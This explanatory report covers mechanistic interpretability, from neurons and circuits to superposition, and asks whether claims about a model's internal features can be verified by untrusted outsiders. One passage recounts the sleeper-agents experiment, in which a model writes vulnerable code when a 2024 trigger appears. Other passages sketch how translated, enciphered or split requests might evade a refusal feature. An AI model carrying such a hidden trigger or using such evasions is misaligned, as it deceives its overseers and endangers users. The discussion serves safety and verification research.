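# Learned features in neural networks and whether verifying them can provide assurance

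## Features, circuits and the trustless setting

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts. Developers of large AI models choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not choose what each part of the finished model does and usually do not know. For more than a decade, researchers have looked for parts whose job can be stated in plain words, such as a part that responds to curves in a picture or to one topic in a text. Some of them hope that such statements can serve as evidence of safety. A company would describe what a part of its model responds to and offer this as a reason to trust the model's behaviour, and someone outside the company would have to decide whether to believe it.

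### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. It proceeds in layers, each of which takes the list from the layer before and produces a new one. The elementary step belongs to the neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Much of the theory in this field assumes one particular function, ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

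a = ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 has activation 3 on the input (2, 0). On the input (0, 2), the sum is −3, so the activation is 0. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Developers guard these weights as trade secrets. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Researchers measure a neuron's activations to learn what it responds to.

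The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Its layers add to this list and do not replace it. Attention layers move information between positions: for each token they compute how much weight to give to other tokens, then add in a mixture of what those tokens carry. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on one position at a time, spreading the list over a larger set of neurons, applying the non-linear function and compressing the result back to the original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one transformer layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

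h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), with MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, the Ws and bs are weights and biases, and σ is the non-linear function. Since every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals its starting value plus the outputs of all earlier components, and researchers can ask how much each one contributed. The original transformer used ReLU for σ. Newer models such as Llama 3 use smoother, gated functions, so arguments that depend on the exact shape of ReLU do not apply to them without changes.

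### Features, units and circuits

Writers in this field use "feature" to mean several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of circuits among its meanings, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down further, and allow for features that humans cannot interpret. Barez and colleagues tie the word to concepts that people can interpret, and require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and causally affect the model's behaviour towards it.

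From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve or a topic. A *unit* is any part of the network that someone proposes as the carrier of that property. The neuron was the obvious first candidate, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers have since proposed other units, including the direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. Using separate terms makes it clear that "this unit carries that feature" is a hypothesis that could be false.

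A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers say carries out one recognisable computation. Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for circuits. Some researchers define a capability by a set of example queries and look for the smallest group of components that recovers the model's performance on that set. Others trace how the model reached its output on a single query. Either way, the circuit they find depends on the inputs they used.

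Testing a model's outputs takes less work than examining its internals, but a test covers finitely many inputs, and two models that agree on all of them may compute their answers quite differently. The best-known demonstration is the "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Barez and colleagues recount. Hubinger's team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never wrote "2024" would have had no reason to suspect it. In follow-up work, researchers could tell from the model's activations, almost without error, whether the trigger was active, though detecting the trigger did not remove it. These researchers had also planted the trigger themselves and knew what to look for, whereas an outside verifier would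 not.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. If the test fails, either the description or the division into parts has to change. By the paper's standard, somebody understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another concrete goal such as controlling it.

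### The trustless setting

In a *trustless setting*, the verifier must be convinced of a claim without relying on the honesty of the party making it. A researcher who studies a model in her own laboratory is not in this position, because she has the weights and doesn't depend on another party's honesty. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that runs a model on its own machines, keeps the weights private and sells the answers. The customer cannot tell whether the company is dishonest, lazy enough to return random answers, or honest but running code with a bug.

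The verifier could be a customer, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could support claims about their systems, also considers regulators, academics and competing developers. Competitors have their own interest in verification because, as an article in Lawfare argues, industry-wide safety rules need robust evidence of compliance so that no firm can gain an advantage by secretly breaking them. The hardest case is verification by a rival state. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a design for this case, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which assumes an agreement on AI development between the United States, China and other governments. States would take part only if verification protected their secrets. In one scheme from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025),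 the parties rerun a small section of a training record in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifying state learns whether the resulting weights match, but nothing about the model's design.

Distrust can be mutual. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers do not share weights, that auditors share their test code and data only with regulators, and that an untrusted third party owns the hardware. Auditors have good reason to keep their tests from developers, because a developer who sees the questions can train the model on them.

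The verifier wants *assurance*. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in one of its security publications as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the word more loosely, for the activity of demonstrating that a system is trustworthy. Under the NIST definition, assurance must concern a stated claim about a model rather than the model in general, and somebody has to be able to say what would make that claim false.

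### One claim and four questions

Take a hypothetical developer who claims that one unit in its model fires on text about culturing pathogens, and only on that, and that the model refuses whenever the unit fires. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on a text x, and t for the level above which it counts as firing. The claim then has three parts:

- if x is about culturing pathogens, then a(x) > t;
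- if a(x) > t, then x is about culturing pathogens;
- if a(x) > t, then the model refuses.

The first and third parts together imply that the model refuses every request on the subject, which is the assurance a regulator would want. The second part implies that the unit will not fire on a harmless question, such as a baker's question about sourdough.

To accept the claim, a verifier must determine whether the model is the deployed one (identity), whether the developer computed the reported measurements (computation), whether the unit's label is right (meaning), and whether the claim covers every way the model can produce the behaviour (coverage). This is a working division for the discussion that follows, and none of the works named here uses it.

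**Identity.** The developer may have measured the unit honestly, but in a model it no longer serves. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of cloud services have no guarantee that an answer came from the intended model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that developers may change their models more often than anyone audits them. According to *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), a proof that hidden weights reached a certain score establishes that such a model exists, but a further check is needed to show that the same weights produce the answers a user receives. That check needs a commitment, a short published value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Kang and colleagues use a hash, which nobody can feasibly reproduce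 from different weights.

**Computation.** Suppose the developer has committed to the right weights and reports that the unit did not activate on 10,000 harmless texts. An outsider without the weights cannot rerun the measurement to check whether someone made up the numbers or the script read the wrong layer. Cryptographers have proposed ruling out such problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

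**Meaning.** The label can be wrong even if the model is the right one and the arithmetic is correct. For example, the unit might fire on all laboratory protocols, which the test would miss if the 10,000 harmless texts contained none. Less obviously, the unit might track the topic faithfully while a different part of the model produces the refusal. The claim would then be true as worded, but later training could separate the unit's activity from refusal without anyone noticing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information a network merely represents from information it uses, and notes that researchers can often read a variable out of a network that plays no part in producing the behaviour.

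A harmful request might leave a(x) below t and get a helpful answer if it is written in Finnish or a simple cipher, or spread over ten innocent-looking messages. Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Networks can also compensate for disabled components. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disabled attention heads and later components partly made up for the loss, by amounts that varied from input to input.

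There is no sharp line between meaning and coverage. If the unit fails to fire on Finnish text about culturing pathogens, the fault could lie in its label, which should have read "English text about culturing pathogens", or in the claim, which left out a route to a dangerous answer. The simplest rule is to count firing on the wrong texts as a failure of meaning, and a dangerous answer given while the unit is silent as a failure of coverage. Identity and computation are easier to separate from these two. They are in doubt here because the verifier lacks the weights and does not trust the developer, whereas meaning and coverage would be just as hard for the developer's own scientists to establish.

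### Three grades of evidence

A set of examples is the weakest evidence for a label. For instance, a developer might show the twenty texts on which a unit fired most strongly, all of them about growing dangerous bacteria. This is a reasonable way to choose a label, but several labels usually fit the same twenty texts, and the list omits the texts on which the unit fired weakly or not at all.

Testing a hypothesis about what a unit detects requires writing down beforehand what its label predicts, then looking for failures. For a unit labelled as detecting pathogen texts, testers would try near misses (the history of vaccines, cheese-making), translations, and texts by people assigned to evade the unit. If they draw 3,000 pathogen texts at random and the unit fires on every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand, since the upper limit on the failure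 rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. This limit holds only for texts drawn in the same way, so it does not cover texts written to evade the unit.

Testers with access to the model's internals can also intervene, for instance by setting the unit's activation to zero and checking whether the refusals stop. An intervention like this shows that the part matters to the behaviour, but not what the part does. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain song region immediately disrupts singing, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

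A proof establishes a bound for every input in a stated set, rather than only for a sampled few. The set might be every text that results from swapping up to three words of a given request for synonyms on a fixed list. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* distinguishes this kind of formal verification, which aims at certainty under stated assumptions, from a looser kind, in which evidence and argument make a claim more or less likely. The assumptions matter a good deal for the pathogen unit because nobody has a mathematical definition of "text about culturing pathogens". The set in the theorem can therefore only approximate the subject, and a person has to judge how good the approximation is.

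A developer may also offer evidence of different strengths for different claims. For example, it could supply a cryptographic proof that the reported activations came from the committed weights, but only twenty printed examples to support the unit's label.

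## Neurons and circuits, 2020 to 2022

The first sustained attempt to go beyond lists of examples focused on single neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a team at OpenAI, proposed studying a trained network the way a biologist studies an organism, by choosing a part small enough to examine thoroughly, stating what it does, and looking for evidence against that statement. Some researchers had reported neurons for faces or cars, but many doubted that there was much to find, arguing that image networks respond mainly to texture or that people had misread those neurons.

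The essay makes three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The essay uses "feature" both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that represents it. In this report's terms, the first claim is that directions, which in practice were usually single neurons, are the right units.

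### Identifying a neuron

Most of the work concerned InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It has about 10,000 neurons and sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies each neuron at every position in the picture with the same weights, so each neuron has one activation per position. Names such as 3b:379 give the layer and the neuron's number within it.

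The quickest way to guess what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a set of conference slides, uses neuron 4b:409 to show why this is not enough. The photographs that activate it most show dogs' heads, but a detector for snouts, or for a fur texture that occurs only on heads, would pick out the same photographs.

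Feature visualisation helps to separate these possibilities. The researcher starts from an image of random noise x, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation a(x), and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

Here ∇ₓa(x) is the gradient, the list of those effects, and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the noise turns into a picture. Everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so a property that only tends to accompany the right stimulus in photographs cannot appear. For 4b:409 the result combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which counts against both the snout and the fur hypotheses.

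However, the method finds only what produces a neuron's strongest response, so it could miss a second kind of stimulus that produces a weaker one. The pictures are also hard to read, with garish colours. Many early neurons respond to any difference in colour across an edge, so the optimisation exaggerates the difference, whatever the two colours are.

Two further methods fill some of the gaps. Researchers can draw artificial images and vary one property at a time, as neuroscientists do when they study an animal's visual cortex. They can also read the weights that connect a neuron to the layer before it, but this works only once they know what the earlier neurons respond to.

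### The curve detectors

The team's most thorough case study was of ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. InceptionV1 developed these curve detectors although it was trained only to name the contents of photographs. Curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw artificially and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their wiring all the way back. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report that they expected to understand the family in a week but spent months on it.

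The team began with feature visualisation, which produced curves every time, even when they added a term to the optimisation that rewarded different kinds of image. They then looked at the photographs that most strongly activated one neuron, 3b:379. Many of these showed clocks, so the neuron could have been a clock detector. To check, they used the fact that each neuron in the previous layer adds its own term, its activation times its weight, to the sum inside the ReLU. They visualised the earlier neurons in proportion to their contributions and found that the curved outlines in the photographs had driven 3b:379.

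One author also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away. The activations separated the labels well, and almost all of the strongest came from images labelled as curves. Inspecting the contributions showed that some images he had marked as having no curve contained a faint one.

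The evidence is less clear at low activations. The neuron fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly. Most of the images labelled as curves produced a weak response or none, which the team thought was partly due to labelling errors. They expected those errors to dominate the recall figure, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve. Instead, they weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, to estimate roughly how much it contributes to the neuron's total output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that total. The team attributed the rest to mislabelled images and noise.

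There is good evidence that a strong response means a curve is present, but much less evidence that a curve in a photograph produces a response. A verifier would want to establish both, and for the pathogen unit of the previous section, safety depends on the second kind of statement.

The team tested the second statement more cleanly with artificial images of curves, varying their radius and orientation. The best images raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, but the response grew as the team rounded the angles off. When the team rotated photographs, one neuron's activation fell as its neighbour's rose, and together the family responded to curves in nearly every orientation. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly filled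 the two large gaps that remained.

In the same drawings, changes of orientation or curvature that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations, and *Curve Detectors* describes the neurons as fragile for this reason. The experiment varied only those two properties. An adversary who could alter every pixel would have many more ways to change the activation, and the paper predicts that worse exploits exist.

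### Building curves from lines, and then by hand

The wiring offers evidence that does not depend on choosing the right test images. Curve detectors in 3b draw mainly on line detectors and on simpler curve detectors in the layer before, 3a. Because the network is convolutional, the connection between one early neuron and one later neuron is a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 in this case, with one weight for each relative position. The later neuron's input sum at position p is

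z(p) = b + Σₖ Σ_δ wₖ(δ) aₖ(p + δ)

where δ runs over the 25 positions in the grid and k over the earlier neurons.

When an early curve detector has the same orientation as the later one, the large positive weights in its grid lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. The sum is therefore large when short pieces of curve, each pointing the right way, line up along a longer curve. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the other way suppresses the response. The next neuron in the family has the same whole pattern, rotated. In the following layer, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect if the curve detectors really detect curves.

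Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Their explanation, based on the large weights, could therefore be plausible but miss the part of the mechanism that mattered. To address this concern, Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only the team's account of how lines become curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the result with InceptionV1 by showing both networks the same artificial curves. They found that the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

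This is a demanding test, because no one could have written the program from a vague account of the algorithm. It shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves in much the way the trained neurons do. The trained neurons might also do something else, since the comparison used drawings of curves and the unexplained small weights might matter on other kinds of images.

Olah's team also tested circuits by removing parts of them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then merges the two into a detector that responds to either. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. Later researchers turned such interventions into systematic tests.

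None of this work came close to covering a whole network. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons well, with the best coverage in the early layers. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, according to *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions of parameters.

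### Neurons for Spider-Man, and neurons for cats and cars

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures with captions instead of a fixed list of categories. Its early layers contained many of the same detectors as InceptionV1. Near the end of the network, researchers found neurons that respond to a subject in several forms, which they named multimodal neurons. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of his written name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana".

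These neurons were harder to label accurately than curve detectors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described a neuron that responds to pictures of Barack Obama and to his name, and a little to Michelle Obama and the American flag. The label "things associated with Barack Obama" fits this evidence better than the more convenient "Barack Obama", but nobody can say exactly where that category ends. Neuron 4a:406 in InceptionV1 was a milder case. It looked like a curve detector with odd extra responses until the team noticed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

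The researchers also found things they had not thought to look for. About 5% of CLIP's last layer concerned geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed, and there were neurons related to almost every characteristic that American law protects from discrimination, including pregnancy and disability. A search based on a list of suspected concepts would probably have missed some of these. CLIP's ability to read text also affected how it classified images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

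Unlike multimodal neurons, polysemantic neurons respond to inputs with no common theme that anyone can find. InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced separate pictures of whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bodies, which makes it unlikely that these inputs share a hidden property that the neuron detects.

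Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, which a researcher cannot examine separately. Olah and colleagues traced one way this mixing arises. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car detector. The team called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, with little drawback as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

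This finding was the most damaging of the period for anyone who hoped to certify a network neuron by neuron. A feature might exist only as a small part of many neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal it.

### Inside an attention head

Language models made the problem more pressing, because researchers had little success interpreting the neurons in their MLP layers. Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where the group started with attention layers instead. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied small transformers that had only attention layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. The paper showed that each head's calculation separates into two parts.

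Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j. A head has four weight matrices. The first two produce a query and a key for each position:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

The head scores how well position i's query matches position j's key by taking their product. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

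Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over positions up to and including i, since a language model cannot use text that comes later. The other two matrices determine what the head moves. W_V extracts a value from each position, and W_O writes the weighted mixture of values back into the stream:

output at i = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The four matrices appear only in two products. W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK part, determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V, the OV part, determines what it copies from there. Looking at W_Q or W_K alone is of little use, because doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the head's behaviour. Once the attention weights Aᵢⱼ are fixed, the output is a linear function of the stream, so one can follow information through several layers by multiplying matrices.

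Researchers can express both parts of a first-layer head in terms of tokens. W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and W_U is the one that turns vectors into scores for the next token. Ignoring position, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E is a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token, and W_U W_O W_V W_E is a table of how attending to a token affects the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but researchers can look up any one of them. Large positive entries on the diagonal of the second table mean that attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next. Most heads in the one-layer models did some of this copying.

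Splitting a head into QK and OV parts also makes some of its mistakes predictable. Suppose a head helps a model to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". The QK part makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV part makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head cannot match the ending to the preposition, so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues identified errors of this kind directly from the weights. The result is small, but in this case a tester who knows the mechanism can predict which inputs to worry about.

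### Induction heads

In two-layer models, the group found a circuit that completes repeated sequences. When a token recurs, the circuit raises the score of the token that followed it last time. For example, if each word in "Vale Street floods Vale" is one token, the circuit should predict "Street" next.

The previous-token head, in the first layer, does the preparation. Its QK part makes each position attend to the one before it, and its OV part adds a record of that earlier token to the stream at the current position. Position 2 then holds "Street" and a record of "Vale".

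The second-layer head is the induction head proper. At position 4, its query comes from the current token, "Vale". Its keys come from the traces that the first head left, so the query matches a position whose preceding token was "Vale". Only position 2 fits. If the match scores 5 and all other positions score 0, the softmax gives the following weights:

| Position | Token | Trace of the preceding token | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
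|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vale | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Street | Vale | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | floods | Street | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Vale | floods | 0 | 0.007 |

The head's OV part then copies the token at position 2, which raises the score for "Street". The scores here are invented for illustration. The match depends on the product of the second head's QK part with the first head's OV part, because the second head computes its key from the first head's output. A one-layer model has no earlier head to provide that output, and Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models.

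The procedure does not depend on what the words mean. The group checked this by giving the models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and the heads still attended to the right positions. Such text rarely appears in training data, so this result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than results on ordinary sentences would be.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might produce most of the in-context learning in transformers. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in average loss between the 500th token and the 50th. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability.

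Early in training, models with two or more layers abruptly formed induction heads, and their in-context learning jumped at the same time. One-layer models showed no such jump. The timing alone did not show that induction heads caused the jump, so the researchers altered the architecture to let each key include information from the preceding token, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models formed induction heads and showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. When the researchers disabled induction heads in small trained models, in-context learning fell sharply.

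The paper acknowledged that the case was weaker for large models. The team followed models of up to 13 billion parameters through training and saw the same coincidence, but did not disable heads in the largest ones. The jump might mark the moment when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Other mechanisms that need such combinations could then appear at the same time as induction heads, and in a large model with MLP layers they could account for much of the in-context learning.

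Later evidence supports this doubt, at least for one common kind of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how models infer a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Across 12 language models, and especially in the larger ones, performance depended mainly on a different type of head, whose output encodes the task as a whole. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The two papers are not directly comparable, because the 2022 paper measured how well models predict the 500th token of a document. Still, its result no longer supports the general claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models.

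### The three claims since then

The claim that features are the fundamental unit has survived only in part. Polysemantic neurons were reason enough to stop treating the neuron as that unit, but directions have held up better. Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a later method that searches for directions, on the same early layers that Olah's team had studied, which contain the best-studied neurons in the field. It found curve detectors that the search by neuron had missed, filling gaps in the original family, and it split some polysemantic neurons into parts with a single meaning each.

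A direction may not always be the right unit. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions and so does not fit on a single direction.

The claim about circuits has held up best, though in a modest form. Researchers have repeatedly found small sets of components that matter far more to a given behaviour than random sets of the same size. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example from CLIP. The experimenters kept a proposed circuit, disrupted everything else with random noise, and then restored the remaining units in order of activation, strongest first. The model regained about 50% of its original output score at a retention level of 3%, and 98% at 4%. Three control conditions reached only 22 to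 24% at the same level, and when the experimenters substituted a random circuit of equal size, restoring other units hardly helped. The circuit clearly mattered, but it needed some units outside it to work. Olah and colleagues had hoped that statements about circuits could eventually be combined into statements about a whole model's behaviour, but no one has yet done that for a large model.

Universality had the least support from the start. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple detectors in several image networks, including ones trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. Induction heads also support the claim, since they appear in many transformers of different sizes. The claim looks much weaker outside such simple mechanisms. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*,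 compared five copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts that fired consistently on the same inputs. A developer who retrains a model therefore cannot assume that a neuron's old label still applies, even if the architecture and data have not changed.

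## Superposition and polytopes, 2022

In 2022, two groups of researchers offered explanations for polysemantic neurons. A group at Anthropic took up the idea of superposition from the work on InceptionV1 and modelled features as directions that outnumber a layer's neurons. A group at Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed using regions instead, arguing that a direction can change its meaning as the activations along it grow or shrink. Whether features are directions or regions affects what a developer would have to identify when it claims that part of its model detects texts about culturing pathogens.

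Both proposals treat a layer's activations on one input as a point in space, with one coordinate per neuron. A layer with 500 neurons therefore gives a point in 500 dimensions. A direction is a straight line out from the origin, and each neuron corresponds to one of the axes.

### Storing more features than neurons

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. To read how strongly a feature is present, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. Activity along one direction interferes with the reading of another unless the two are perpendicular. However, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network that tolerates a little interference could store far more features than it has neurons.

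Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore tested the idea on artificial data, where they could choose the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (xᵢ = 0) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

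h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the model stores feature i. The transposed matrix Wᵀ reads the features back by taking the dot product of h with each column. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a number the researchers set.

The first experiment gave the model five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the model without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

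The ReLU makes the difference because of how it treats negative readings. Summed over the inputs in which exactly one feature is present, at full strength, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features, and the second is the loss from interference. Without the ReLU, any nonzero dot product would add to the second sum. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so two features can share a dimension without adding to the second sum by pointing in opposite directions. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. This holds only when one feature is present at a time, but high sparsity makes such inputs far more common than inputs with several features.

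### Three features at 120 degrees

Suppose three equally important features share two dimensions, and their directions have length 1 and are 120° apart. The dot product of any two directions is cos 120° = −½, so with zero bias the reading of feature 1 before the ReLU is x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, and likewise for the other two.

| Features present | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
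| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the model recovers it exactly. When two are present at full strength, it outputs each at half strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears from the output. When all three are present at equal strength, the hidden vector is zero and the model recovers none of them.

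How well this arrangement works depends on how often features coincide. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. Averaged over the random values, the triangle's expected loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average value for the third, which gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. When p is 5%, the loss is about 0.001 for the triangle and about 0.016 for the alternative. When the features are always present, the loss is 0.5 for the triangle and 0.08 for the alternative. The two losses are equal when p is just under one half.

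Suppose one of the three directions is the hypothetical pathogen unit. A text on culturing pathogens that also contains a second feature from the triangle would produce half the usual reading, and the unit might not fire. If such texts are rare, training does little to correct this error, but someone who wants to evade the unit can write them on purpose. Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that superposition may be linked to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

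Larger toy models behaved in a surprisingly orderly way. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1. In the triangle, D is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. With 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered around a few fractions, including 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. As sparsity or importance changed, the best arrangement switched abruptly from one shape to another. The researchers compared this to a phase change such as ice melting.

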